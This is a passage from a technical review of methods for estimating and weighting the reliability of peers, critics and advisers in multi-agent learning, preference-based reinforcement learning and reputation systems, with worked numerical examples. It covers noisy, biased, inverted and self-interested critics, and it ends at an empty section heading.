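The full method keeps separate estimates of how often each critic gives each answer when the truth is "good" and when it is "bad", so it can represent critic C's bias. Guo and colleagues' grid-world learner applies the same idea incrementally, revising its trainers' records after every combined verdict. Language models can make a looser inference of this kind by reading a history of their teammates' answers.

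Like preferences, votes alone can't show which critics are reversed. If the learner swapped "good" and "bad" in all its inferred answers and replaced each critic's accuracy with its complement (0.9 with 0.1, for example), the votes would be equally probable. Starting from the majority's answers therefore relies on the majority being reliable, but testing critics on a few items with known answers can reveal which are reversed even when the majority is unreliable.

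Copying does subtler damage. Suppose that X is right 90% of the time, Y is right 70% of the time, and Z repeats whatever Y says. Y and Z now form a majority on every item, so the method first estimates their accuracy at 100% and X's at only 66%, which is how often X and Y agree. Further rounds change nothing, because the method treats Y and Z as independent. Language models with similar training may come close to this without copying each other, since they can make the same mistakes for the same reasons.

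### Rewards that arrive later

A learner that acts can test a peer's advice by following it and observing the reward. The reward comes from the environment rather than from anyone's opinion, so in principle it can expose a mistake that everybody shares. But it often comes long after the advice, when many other decisions have also affected the result. Reinforcement learners deal with the delay by using their own value estimates, so the learner's opinions again affect how it scores the peer.

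In *Peer Learning*, Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023) studied groups of agents that learn the same task from scratch at the same time, each in its own copy of the environment. At every step, a learner sends its current state to its peers, and each peer suggests an action. The learner then picks one of these suggestions or its own. The probability of picking peer j's suggestion is proportional to exp(vⱼ/τ), where vⱼ is the trust score for peer j and τ is a temperature that controls how strongly the learner favours high scores.

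The researchers tried three ways to set vⱼ. In the simplest, the learner uses its value estimate for the suggested action, no matter who suggested it. The second keeps a score for each peer and updates it after each suggestion the learner follows:

vⱼ ← (1 − α)vⱼ + α[R + γQ(next situation)]

Here R is the immediate reward, Q is the learner's estimate of the reward still to come, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how fast the score changes. The experiments used α = 0.99, so by this formula the latest outcome almost completely replaces the old score. The third way uses the same update but pools all the learners' experience, so each peer has one score for the whole group.

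The last two overrate a peer that the learner happens to follow in favourable situations. A variant therefore subtracts Q(current situation), the reward that the learner expected from following its own choice. Suppose that a move brings no immediate reward, γ is 0.9, the learner values the new situation at 8, and it had expected 6. The peer scores 0.9 × 8 − 6 = 1.2. If the learner wrongly values the new situation at 5, the same good advice scores −1.5. Derstroff and colleagues point out that beginners may reject an expert's advice simply because their own value estimates are still poor.

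Trust played a modest role in their results when all peers were honest. On a 0-to-100 scale of learning speed, averaged over four tasks with simulated bodies, a learner on its own scored 59.7 and one that picked among its peers' suggestions at random scored 65.0. The trust-based versions ranged from 62.6 to 68.2. Some therefore did worse than random choice, and the best beat it by 3.2 points, less than the 5.3 points that random choice gained over learning alone. Each version had only five runs. In the fuller comparison that followed, the combined method beat random choice in three of six tasks and lost to it in the other three.

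Trust mattered more when one peer was hostile. In a room where the only reward came from reaching a goal, the researchers added a peer that always steered others away from it. Wrong steps brought no immediate penalty, so the agents could detect the bad advice from their value estimates but not from immediate reward. The group learned to avoid the hostile peer's advice and still learned faster than a single agent. In another test, two learners shared a group with a fixed expert and a fixed novice. The learners soon avoided the novice, and they stopped favouring the expert once they had overtaken it.

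Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, deal with the beginner's problem by separating evaluation from learning. They argue that a learner that does both at once may discard a good adviser too early, particularly if the adviser is still adapting to its opponents. Their system, ADMIRAL, can therefore begin with a trial period for each adviser. During the trial, the learner updates its value estimates by

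Q ← (1 − α)Q + α[r + β × (value of the next situation if everyone follows the adviser)]

where r is the reward and β plays the part of γ above. The learner follows the adviser with a fixed probability and sometimes moves at random, so a bad first impression can't end the trial. In the researchers' own example, two agents each earn a reward of 2, with α and β both 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero. The first update gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Next, the adviser recommends each of two moves to both agents with equal probability, so there is only a one-in-four chance that they repeat the one pair of moves that has a value so far. The next situation is then worth 0.25 × 1.8 = 0.45, and the second update gives 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.9 × (2 + 0.9 × 0.45) = 2.34.

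After the trial, the learner sets the adviser's initial influence by where its total reward falls between that of a random adviser and the maximum possible:

initial influence = (reward with this adviser − reward with a random adviser) / (maximum reward − reward with a random adviser)

In a small maze where two agents had to coordinate, the maximum score was 3,800 and a random adviser led to 930. Three other advisers led to scores of 3,560, 1,700 and 1,030, and received influences of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 after rounding up. The random adviser received 0. In the main learning phase, an adviser's influence is the probability that the learner follows it at a given step, and this declines steadily as training proceeds. The learner uses the ordinary update in this phase, based on the value of the moves it expects the agents to make next instead of those the adviser recommends. Learners with the best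 adviser did well from early on, and the rest needed more episodes to reach a similar level.

The trial is long. It took 2,000 episodes per adviser in the maze, as many as the learning that followed, and 100,000 games per adviser in Pommerman, a board game with bombs. The trial also produces only one number for each adviser, although the researchers stress that an adviser may be excellent in some situations and poor in others.

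### How a wrong learner loses the peers who are right

Suppose a learner has a mistaken belief about one kind of problem and gets only 40% of those problems right. By the agreement formula, it agrees with a 90%-accurate peer on 42% of them and with a guesser on 50%. It therefore trusts the guesser more than the accurate peer, and a peer with the same mistaken belief most of all.

If trust also decides whom the learner asks, the mistake can become permanent. Under the selection rule in *Peer Learning*, a peer that scores 1 point below its only rival is still chosen 27% of the time when the temperature is 1. But the rule allows the temperature to fall during training, and at 0.1 the same peer is chosen about once in 22,000 times. The learner then has almost no chance to discover that the peer was right, so the peer's score stays low, as the provider's did in the previous section after the buyer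 stopped hiring them.

Philosophers of science have modelled the same failure among researchers. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) describe agents who gather and share evidence, and who do better if their beliefs are true. The agents treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs differ from their own. Groups with opposing beliefs can then form and stay apart, even though one side is wrong and everyone is trying to find the truth. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) notes that this happens regardless of the network's structure, so adding connections between the agents won't prevent it.

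A small example shows how people get stuck with a false belief. A new treatment is better than the old one, but doctors will try it only if they think this is more likely than not. One believer starts with a probability of 0.70 that the new treatment is better, and each round her results double the odds in its favour. A sceptic sees all her results but discounts them. If their beliefs differ by d, his belief moves only a fraction 1 − 2d as far as it would if he fully trusted her, and once d reaches 0.5 he ignores her. The table follows two such sceptics, each paired only with the believer.

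| After round | Believer | Sceptic who starts at 0.40 | Sceptic who starts at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.95 | tries it himself | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.97 | | 0.44 |

The first sceptic crosses 0.5 in time and starts to collect evidence of his own. The second is also moving in the right direction, but the believer's good evidence raises her confidence faster than his rises, and the growing gap between their beliefs leaves her with no influence on him. If he had trusted her fully, he would have reached 0.52 after a single round.

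*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to agents with several beliefs and examines how polarized beliefs can become correlated even though everyone relies on evidence. Something similar could happen to a learner that keeps one trust score per peer for all subjects, since a dispute over one subject lowers the peer's influence on all the others.

### Ways to keep the dissenters

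The obvious remedy is for the learner to keep asking peers it distrusts. Pescetelli and Yeung tested this by simulating two groups of agents, one biased towards answer A and the other towards B. From halfway through, the agents could revise their biases in light of experience. When they chose partners at random, both groups soon lost their biases, even without feedback. When they chose partners by trust and feedback was scarce, the biases persisted because agents kept asking others who shared them. Discounting advice from less trusted peers increased the separation between the groups.

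Asking peers isn't enough if the learner gives their answers no weight. The second sceptic saw all of the believer's results. If he had given her evidence at least a tenth of its full weight after getting stuck, he would have passed 0.5 in four more rounds. One trial of his own, with results like hers, would have taken him from 0.44 to 0.61. A minimum weight also gives bad peers some influence. The learner can limit the harm by asking a distrusted peer for its verdict, recording it without acting on it, and scoring it if the right answer later becomes known. That works for verdicts and predictions, but not for recommended actions, since the learner sees only the results of the action it takes.

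Outside feedback is the stronger remedy, and in Pescetelli and Yeung's simulation it removed the biases even when agents chose their partners by trust. If feedback is limited, the learner can use it to check disputes. In Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, participants were most likely to confuse an accurate adviser who often disagreed with them and an inaccurate one who often agreed. When these advisers disagreed with the participant, the accurate one was right 62.5% of the time and the inaccurate one 25%. Checking about 12 disputes per adviser would tell them apart with 95% confidence, compared with about 38 checks on items drawn at random. But a learner that checks only disputes will never find the mistakes it shares with its peers, so it also needs to check some answers they agree on.

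## Telling noise, bias and exploitation apart

Critic C from the first section approves all good work and half of all bad work. If half of the work is good, C is right 75% of the time. A noisy critic that misjudges a quarter of good work and a quarter of bad work is also right 75% of the time. A learner that keeps one accuracy score per critic trusts both equally, even though C's rejections are always correct and a quarter of the noisy critic's are wrong.

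One useful measure is how much a critic's verdict reduces the learner's uncertainty, in bits. A verdict that settles a question with two equally likely answers provides 1 bit, and a verdict chosen by coin flip provides 0 bits.

| Critic | Accuracy | Information per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A, accurate | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| B, noisy | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| A noisy critic as accurate as C | 75% | 0.19 bits |
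| C, biased | 75% | 0.31 bits |
| E, anti-aligned | 20% | 0.28 bits |

E has the lowest accuracy in the table but provides almost ten times as much information as B. The learner gets that information only if it handles E's verdicts correctly. It can discard a peer's feedback, treat it as less certain, translate it or invert it, and each option suits a different kind of critic.

### Discarding

In 2004, Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska proposed a filter for unfair ratings of online sellers. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen describe it in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*. The filter first combines everyone's ratings of a seller into one beta score. It then takes the beta distribution of each rater's ratings and marks off the two tails, such as the lowest and highest 1%. If the combined score falls in either tail, the filter drops that rater. For a rater with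 seven good reports and one bad one, the tails lie below 0.46 and above 0.98, so the filter would drop that rater if the combined score were 0.40.

This filter works badly for critics like ours. Suppose all five judge the same 40 items by one worker, half the items are good, and none affects D's interest. On average, A, B, D and E approve 20 items each and C approves 30. The combined score of 0.55 falls in C's lower tail, which ends at about 0.56, so the filter drops C, whose rejections are never wrong. It keeps E, who approved the usual number of items, although 16 of E's 20 approvals went to bad work. The filter compares only totals, which may be enough for someone deciding whether to buy from a seller, but a learner needs to know which items were good.

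The filter also depends on most raters being fair. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, it performed much worse when most buyers were dishonest. Its advantage is that the learner needs no experience of its own. When buyers had little experience and most raters were honest, the filter did better than TRAVOS, which relies on the buyer's own records.

### Shrinking towards ignorance

*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) judges a source by what happened after its earlier opinions. It keeps separate records for high and low opinions, so a source can count as reliable when it criticises and unreliable when it praises.

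1. The learner turns the report into a beta score, here 0.70, and finds which of five equal intervals contains it. In this case it is the interval from 0.6 to 0.8.
2. It looks up earlier jobs for which the peer had given an opinion in the same interval. Say there were 20, of which 14 went well.
3. It forms a beta distribution from those outcomes and works out how much of it lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The answer, 0.69, is the estimated probability that the peer's opinion is accurate.
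4. It moves the report towards complete ignorance, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The report keeps only 69% of its distance from each of those values, which gives it a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.12.
5. It converts these two numbers back into counts and gets 8.5 good jobs and 4.4 bad ones.

The peer's 100 observations now count as about 13. Large claims shrink the most, so a peer can't gain much influence by inventing a long history. If the learner has no record of the peer, the probability in step 3 equals the width of the interval, 0.2, and the same report counts for little more than one observation.

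If only 6 of the 20 earlier jobs had gone well, the probability would be 0.004 and the report would count for almost nothing. This protects the learner but wastes information, because a peer whose "70%" regularly means 30% is still informative. The method therefore suits B, and it can give C's rejections more weight than its approvals, but it can only ignore E's reports.

Teacy and colleagues tested TRAVOS with 20 sources and 101 simulated providers. When half of the sources lied, the buyer's error fell as it gained experience with them, while the 2004 filter's error stayed the same because the filter doesn't learn from experience. When all 20 lied, both methods did worse than a buyer who assumed a 50% success rate for every provider, although TRAVOS did better than the filter. The filter did slightly better when every source was noisy and the buyer had dealt with each source fewer than ten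 times. The researchers think removing outliers was enough in that case because the noise averaged out to zero.

Learning whom to ignore also takes time. When half the sources lied and buyers had only 10 past dealings with each, buyers who added testimony to their own experience temporarily made larger errors than those who used their own experience alone. The effect disappeared with 20 past dealings.

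### Translating

A learner can also work out what a peer's ratings mean. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) presents BLADE, a system that does this by estimating how likely each adviser is to give each rating, given what the seller actually did.

In one example, a buyer knows from ten purchases that a seller nearly always delivers on time, but an adviser rates that seller "unsatisfied" nine times out of ten. When the adviser rates an unfamiliar seller "satisfied" nine times out of ten, the buyer concludes that the unfamiliar seller is usually late. The adviser may be lying, or may care about the condition of the goods rather than delivery times. The buyer doesn't need to know which, as long as the adviser stays consistent.

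For our critics, the learner needs two numbers each: how often the critic approves good work and how often it approves bad work. For C, these are 1 and 0.5. When half the work is good, Bayes' rule gives

probability that approved work is good = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.67

The same calculation gives a probability of 0.6 for work that B approves and 0.2 for work that E approves. Translation therefore discounts B's verdicts and inverts E's without a separate rule for either. If a critic answers at random, its verdict has no effect and the probability stays at 0.5.

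The two numbers also remain valid when the share of good work changes. If 90% of the work is good, an item that C approves is good with probability 0.95. TRAVOS instead records how often things went well after each kind of opinion, and that frequency changes with the share of good work even if the peer behaves the same way.

However, the learner has more to estimate. For a ten-point scale and two kinds of work, it needs 18 independent numbers per critic, and it must estimate all of them from items whose quality it knows. Ratings that a critic rarely gives may stay hard to interpret for a long time.

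Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with TRAVOS and the 2004 filter in a market with 20 advisers, 11 sellers the buyer knew and 11 it didn't. As the share of deceptive advisers rose from zero to 100%, the errors of the other two methods grew and BLADE's stayed the same. With noisy advisers, all three did about equally well. The deceptive advisers always reported the exact opposite of what they had seen, which is the easiest kind of deception to correct for. BLADE could also use its direct experience with half of the sellers to learn the direction of each adviser's bias.

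### Inverting preferences

When there are only two possible answers and a critic is equally unreliable on both, translation means inverting the critic's answers or giving them less weight. Hosseini and colleagues use this for pairwise preferences. Their system, TriTrust-PBRL (preference-based reinforcement learning), learns one signed trust value for each expert, along with a reward function R that scores every attempt at a task.

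Let ΔR be the reward of the first attempt in a pair minus that of the second. The model assumes that expert k prefers the first attempt with probability

σ(αₖ × ΔR), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and αₖ is the trust value. If ΔR is 2, an expert with a trust value of 1 prefers the first attempt 88% of the time, an expert with 0 half the time, and an expert with −1 only 12% of the time. With every trust value fixed at 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to learn rewards from preferences.

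The learner adjusts the rewards and the trust values to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. It does this by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce a measure of error. For the trust value, the gradient is the sum over the expert's comparisons of

(σ(αₖΔR) − y) × ΔR

where y is 1 if the expert preferred the first attempt and 0 otherwise. A negative gradient raises trust, and a positive one lowers it. Suppose that the learner already knows the first attempt is better by 2, and that the expert's trust value is 0, so the model predicts either answer with probability 0.5.

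- A reliable expert picks the first attempt. The gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 2 = −1, so trust rises.
- An anti-aligned expert picks the second. The gradient is (0.5 − 0) × 2 = 1, so trust becomes negative.
- A noisy expert picks each half the time, and the two effects cancel out. If chance has raised its trust to 0.5, the model predicts 0.73, and the average gradient is 0.46, which brings trust back down towards 0.

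If all the pairs had this same gap, trust would settle where the model's prediction matched the expert's record. An expert that picked the better attempt 80% of the time would end up with a trust of 0.69, and one that did so 20% of the time would end up at −0.69. If an expert was never wrong, its trust would grow without limit.

Each comparison's influence on the reward function is also proportional to αₖ. An expert with zero trust has no influence, and a negative αₖ reverses the comparison's effect. So when an anti-aligned expert prefers the worse attempt, the learner raises the reward of the better one.

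### Keeping the two updates apart

The basic method caused problems in practice because the data constrain only the product of trust and reward gap, not the size of the trust values themselves. These values start at 0.01, so the reward function would learn almost nothing, and a few experts could later become far too influential. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use tanh to limit each value to between −1 and 1, then divide by the largest absolute value, so every expert starts with an effective trust of 1.

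This gives noisy experts too much influence at first, so the system also multiplies each expert's part of the reward error by a weight proportional to the absolute value of its trust. An expert with 0.3 times the highest trust then has 0.09 times the highest influence. An anti-aligned expert with a trust value near −1 still has full influence, in the opposite direction.

With the extra weight, a learner that adjusted everything together could reduce its error by shrinking the weight of an expert whose answers it predicted badly, even if that expert was right. The system avoids this by using two separate errors. It updates the rewards with the trust values and weights fixed, and it updates the trust values with the reward gaps fixed and the extra weights left out.

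In a simulated walking task with two reliable experts, two noisy ones and one anti-aligned one, the full system reached a reward of about 950. Without the extra weights, it plateaued at about 550. Hosseini and colleagues also replaced the signed trust values with Dawid and Skene's method from the previous section. This version could represent the same three kinds of expert, but it learned more slowly, levelled off at about 850 and became unstable late in training.

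### Why the signs can all be wrong

Suppose that three experts prefer attempt X to attempt Y, and a fourth prefers Y. Perhaps X is better and the fourth expert is anti-aligned, or perhaps Y is better and the other three are. As with the votes in the previous section, the model can't tell the difference, because reversing every reward gap and every trust value leaves their products unchanged:

(−αₖ) × (−ΔR) = αₖ × ΔR

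Every preference has the same probability in both cases, so collecting more preferences from the same experts doesn't help.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the only ambiguity that matters is whether the signs of all the trust values and rewards are flipped. If two solutions fit equally well, the product of trust and reward gap must be the same in both for every comparison. For each expert, one solution's reward gaps must therefore be a fixed multiple of the other's. When two experts have judged the same pair of attempts, their multiples must match. If such overlaps link all the experts, and the comparisons link all the attempts, the same multiple applies throughout. Because the largest trust value always has size 1, that multiple must be 1 or −1. The learner can also add a constant to all the rewards, but this changes no comparison. In the robot experiments,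 no two experts judged the same pair, so the proof doesn't cover those experiments.

The solution the learner finds depends on how training starts. With the *stabilized* start, all rewards are equal at first, so the first update counts every expert equally and follows the majority. Experts who agree with the majority then gain trust. With the *standard* start, the learner begins with large random rewards, and experts who happen to agree with them gain trust first.

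To test this, the researchers gave simulated experts descriptions of made-up attempts with known true rewards. The table shows how often, over 200 runs per panel, the learned rewards pointed in the right direction, meaning they had a correlation above 0.5 with the true rewards.

| Panel | Standard start | Stabilized start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 noisy | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 36% | 100% |
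| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

The same starting point fails on most runs with a reliable majority, so the 62.5% isn't evidence of robustness. The random rewards were also unusually large, with a typical gap of 1.4, which makes an untrained model about 80% confident in its first predictions. With gaps up to 0.5, about what an ordinary small neural network would start with, panels with a reliable majority succeeded in at least 92% of runs.

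The researchers then tried all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, noisy and adversarial experts in a panel of ten. When reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, the stabilized start found the right direction about 99% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the standard start. The stabilized start did about as well as chance when the two groups were equal, and it chose the wrong direction when adversarial experts outnumbered reliable ones. Noisy experts hardly affected this boundary, although large numbers of them made it less sharp. Reliable experts therefore don't need to be a majority of the panel, as long as they outnumber the adversarial ones.

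A few comparisons with known answers can also show whether the learned rewards have the right signs. For example, if the rewards rank 90% of pairs correctly when the signs are right, they rank 10% correctly when the signs are wrong. Each known comparison they rank correctly multiplies the odds that the signs are right by 9, so three in a row raise even odds to 729 to 1.

### Weaker adversaries and robots

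Adversarial experts may not be wrong all the time. Hosseini and colleagues tested two weaker kinds alongside three reliable experts. The first consistently but weakly favored the worse attempt, and its trust value was still negative, though closer to zero. The second answered honestly except on a random 25% or 50% of comparisons, where it reversed its answers. Its trust value ended up slightly positive at 25% and near zero at 50%. With the stabilized start, the learner found the right reward direction in all of these runs. But it had only one trust value for the expert, so it could only average the honest and reversed answers.

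The robot-control tests put the method into a full learning loop based on PEBBLE, an existing system that alternates between learning rewards from preferences and training a policy on those rewards. The other systems tested were RIME, which removes or flips individual comparisons that look wrong, and MCP, which blends comparisons to dilute bad ones. A learner with access to the true reward served as the upper reference point.

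In the first section's task, where a robot arm had to sweep an object into place, TriTrust-PBRL reached an 85% success rate, RIME reached about half that, and MCP and PEBBLE stayed near zero. In a task where a simulated animal had to run, TriTrust-PBRL reached a reward of about 800, close to the learner with the true reward, while RIME, the best of the other three, reached at most 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, where PEBBLE did much worse. TriTrust-PBRL's advantage in the sweeping and running tasks was smaller when the fourth expert was noisy instead of adversarial.

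Each test used ten runs, and most experts were always reliable. RIME and MCP try to find bad comparisons without using information about who made them, and the researchers acknowledge that these systems weren't designed to handle an expert whose preferences are consistently reversed. The tests therefore show that knowing who gave each preference helps when one expert is always wrong, but they provide less evidence about experts whose honesty varies.

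### When inversion is dangerous

Inverting a good critic's verdicts does more damage than ignoring them. If a critic is right 80% of the time, ignoring it only loses information, while inverting it gives the learner verdicts that are wrong 80% of the time. A learner can easily make this mistake when a critic's record is short. A critic with 60% accuracy gets three or fewer of ten checks right about 5% of the time, so a learner with many critics will probably see a few such records. It should invert a critic's verdicts only when the upper end of the confidence interval for that critic's accuracy is below 0.5.

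A peer that knows the learner inverts its verdicts can get the learner to accept bad work just by rejecting it, as an honest critic would. An inverted peer therefore has as much power over the learner as a trusted peer whose weight has the same magnitude.

Suppose E has long been right 20% of the time, then starts giving only correct verdicts. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, its trust score rises above 0.5 after five checked verdicts. If only one item in twenty is a check, the learner will have reversed about 100 correct verdicts by then. Without forgetting, and with 100 checks already on record, the score would take about 60 more checks, or 1,200 items, to pass 0.5. E could also avoid detection for longer by giving correct verdicts only on the few items it targets and continuing to give wrong ones on everything else.

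The same trick works against translation, because Regan and colleagues' method also depends on a consistent adviser. Inversion is therefore safest when the peer's reversal has a cause that doesn't depend on the learner's weights, such as a misread scale, swapped labels or opposite tastes. If the peer may have a motive for reversing its feedback, the learner should instead give it zero weight, so that nothing it says has any influence.

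### Errors that follow a peer's interest

D, the exploitative critic, is right 95% of the time, and its motive shows only in where its errors occur. If the learner checks 200 of D's verdicts, chosen at random, the typical result looks like this:

| Items | Checks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| D has no stake | 180 | 0 |
| D has a stake, good work | 10 | 0 |
| D has a stake, bad work | 10 | 10 |

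A noisy critic would make errors in all three rows. C would make errors on bad work whether or not it had a stake. D's error rate on bad work rises from zero to 100% when it has a stake, and every error benefits D. Teacy and colleagues point out that a rater may overrate a partner and underrate a competitor, so the learner should look separately at work that would help the critic and work that would hurt it.

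Small samples can hide the pattern. In 20 checks, D typically has a stake in two items and makes one error, on one of those two. An error placed at random would fall there 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence. In 40 checks, D typically makes two errors, both among the four items in which it has a stake. This would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

Most exploitative critics would be harder to catch, because they would also make ordinary mistakes and would not lie every time. A critic might normally reject 90% of bad work but only 60% when it has a stake. The learner would need about ten bad items involving that stake to notice the difference with 95% confidence. If such items make up one in twenty, that takes about 200 random checks, so checking items where the critic has something to gain is more efficient.

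Even a clear difference may be innocent, because the items in which D has a stake may be harder. The learner can test this by checking how accurate disinterested critics are on the same items. If A's accuracy also drops there, for example from 90% to 70%, difficulty probably explains part of D's drop.

Raters may also have had different experiences. Teacy and colleagues note that a provider may work harder for a customer it values, such as a partner. The partner's glowing report can then be honest and still mislead everyone else. Their method discounts the report whether or not it is honest. The learner would have to show the partner exactly the same work that the other critics judged to find out whether the partner is honest.

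The programmer who wrote a tool may be the best judge of work done with it, but may also gain if more people use it. If the learner asks this programmer only about that tool, every verdict involves a stake, so there are no disinterested ones to compare. One solution is to change the stake and keep the work the same, for instance by hiding who did the work or which tool they used. If the verdict changes when the critic learns what was hidden, the difficulty of the work can't be the reason.

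If the learner doesn't know a peer's interests, it can keep a separate record for each pair of critic and author, as buyers do for witnesses and providers in Yu and colleagues' work. This can reveal that a critic favours a particular author even if the learner doesn't know why, but it splits the evidence into many short records, so patterns take longer to detect.

Regan and colleagues consider an adviser who is honest about every seller except a partner, and argue that it would have little effect because many other advisers would rate the same seller. The effect depends on how many others there are. In the first section's panel of five, D's self-interested vote alone more than halved the chance of rejecting a bad item. The simulated liars in Regan and colleagues' experiments and in those of Teacy and colleagues misreport every seller, so neither study tests this kind of adviser. In Hosseini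 and colleagues' experiments, adversaries that lied at random 25% of the time still had slightly positive trust values, so D, which lies on only 5% of items, would probably get a much higher one. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust to future work.

Once the learner has found the pattern, it can treat D as two critics. It should fully trust D's verdicts where D has no stake, because they are always right, and give no weight to D's approval where D has a stake, because D approves everything there.

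## Turning trust into weight, and what the weights reward

After estimating how accurate its critics are, the learner has to decide how much weight to give each verdict when the critics disagree. This problem has an exact solution if the questions have two possible answers and the critics' errors are independent.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

Suppose that good and bad work are equally common, and that a critic judges either kind correctly with probability p. Its approval multiplies the odds that the work is good by p/(1 − p), and its rejection divides them by the same number. With independent errors, the learner can multiply the factors from all its critics. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each critic adds or subtracts

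weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

The learner accepts the work if the total is above zero. Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in 1982, and no other way of combining the same verdicts is right more often.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 90% (critic A) | 2.20 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% (critic B) | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% (critic E) | −1.39 |

A outweighs five critics like B combined (total weight 2.03), but not six. E's weight is negative, which reverses its verdicts, as a negative learned trust value would.

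C needs two weights, one for approvals and one for rejections. An approval has weight ln(p/q), where p is how often the critic approves good work and q is how often it approves bad work. C approves all good work and half of bad work, so its approval has weight ln(1/0.5) = 0.69. Its rejections are never wrong, so they have unlimited weight. When D's own interest is at stake, it approves all work, so its approval has weight ln(1/1) = 0.

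With these weights, the panel from the first section has a 0.914 probability of rejecting the bad item that serves D's interest, compared with 0.366 under equal votes and 0.9 for A alone. The improvement over A comes from C, because B and the inverted E together weigh only 1.79, too little to overrule A.

If good and bad work aren't equally common, the learner adds the logarithm of the starting odds. When 90% of the work is good, that logarithm is 2.20, which equals A's weight, so a rejection from A alone leaves the learner undecided. With K possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a critic's weight becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)). A critic that picks the right one of ten options half the time therefore gets the same weight as A does on yes-or-no questions.

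### When the accuracy is an estimate

A learner that puts the beta score into the formula gets a very simple weight. For a critic with r right verdicts and s wrong ones, it is

weight = ln((r + 1) / (s + 1))

A critic with 8 of 10 verdicts right gets a weight of 1.10, and one with 80 of 100 right gets 1.35. A critic with 10 of 10 right gets 2.40, whereas using the plain fraction of right verdicts would give it unlimited weight.

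For a single decision, this weight already allows for the uncertainty in the score if all accuracies were equally likely at the start. If most critics are mediocre, the weight is too large. For example, if, as before, one critic in ten is 80% accurate and the rest are 60% accurate, a critic that has been right 8 times out of 10 has an expected accuracy of 64%. That justifies a weight of 0.59, about half of what the beta score gives.

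Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, studied how errors in estimating critics' accuracy affect a weighted vote. In one example, three critics have true accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, but the learner estimates them at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. With the true values, the learner would always follow the third critic and be right 90% of the time. With the estimates, the first two critics can outvote the third, and the learner's accuracy falls to 79%, although it would calculate 83% from its own estimates.

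Errors of this kind matter less when they cancel out. Bai and colleagues prove that if the estimates are right on average, so is the accuracy that the learner calculates for its own decisions. The learner still does worse than it would with the true values, but they derive a fairly tight limit on the loss, and adding more critics hardly changes it. Overestimating a critic usually does more harm than underestimating it. Bai and colleagues also avoid the risks of inversion by giving no weight to critics below 50% accuracy.

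### When critics share errors

All of this assumes that the critics' errors are independent, and the sum can be badly wrong when they aren't. Suppose that five 60%-accurate critics judge independently half the time and all repeat a single opinion the other half. If all five reject an item, their weights add up to 2.03, but the correct figure is 0.50, only slightly more than one such critic's weight. Under the formula, six of these critics would overrule A even though their evidence doesn't justify it.

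Accuracy records for individual critics can't reveal this problem, since each of the five is right 60% of the time. The learner has to look at how often they make the same mistakes. If it doesn't have enough data for that, it can group critics that are likely to share errors, such as copies of the same language model, and give each group the weight of a single critic. This wastes some information if their errors turn out to be independent.

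### Simpler weights

Many systems use the trust score itself as the weight, or drop every critic whose score falls below a cut-off. The table shows how often a panel of A and five independent critics like B is right under each rule.

| Weighting | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal votes, ties broken at random | 77% |
| Proportional to the trust score | 86% |
| Proportional to the trust score minus 0.5 | 89.9% |
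| Only critics above 70% | 90% |
| Log-odds | 90% |

Weights proportional to the trust score do poorly because they give a critic who guesses at random half the weight of a perfect one. Subtracting 0.5 from the score fixes most of this, as does using Jøsang and Ismail's rescaled score, which runs from −1 to 1. The rescaled score is nearly proportional to the log-odds for accuracies close to 50%, and it stays bounded even when a critic has a flawless record, so it is a sensible choice when the estimates are rough.

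The cut-off matches the best rule here only because the five weaker critics can't overrule A under that rule. If there were 101 of them, their majority would be 98% accurate, but a learner that dropped them would still have only A's 90% accuracy. A cut-off also makes a critic's influence change abruptly when a small change in its score takes it past the threshold.

### How people weight sources of known credibility

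*Disinformation elicits learning biases*, published in *eLife*, reports an experiment in which participants knew exactly how reliable each source of feedback was. They repeatedly chose between two options that paid off at different rates, but they never saw the payoffs. Instead, one of three computerised agents told them whether they had won. The three-star agent always told the truth, the two-star agent told it 75% of the time, and the one-star agent half the time. The researchers explained these rates and quizzed participants on them before the task.

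The log-odds rule gives a report from the two-star agent a weight of 1.10 and one from the one-star agent a weight of zero, because the one-star agent's reports were random. Participants learned more from more credible agents, but they also learned from the one-star agent. In simulations based on their behaviour, learning from these random reports made choices less accurate.

An earlier version of the experiment, with agents that were truthful 100%, 85%, 70% and 50% of the time, found no evidence that people learned from the random agent, so their failure to ignore it in the main experiment may depend on the details of the task. In both versions, people gave extra weight to good news from the less credible agents. They also learned more from reports that their existing beliefs made more plausible, and this effect was larger than in any of the simulated learners used for comparison. In the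 main experiment, even the fully truthful agent had more influence when its report followed one from a less credible agent.

### Multiplicative weights

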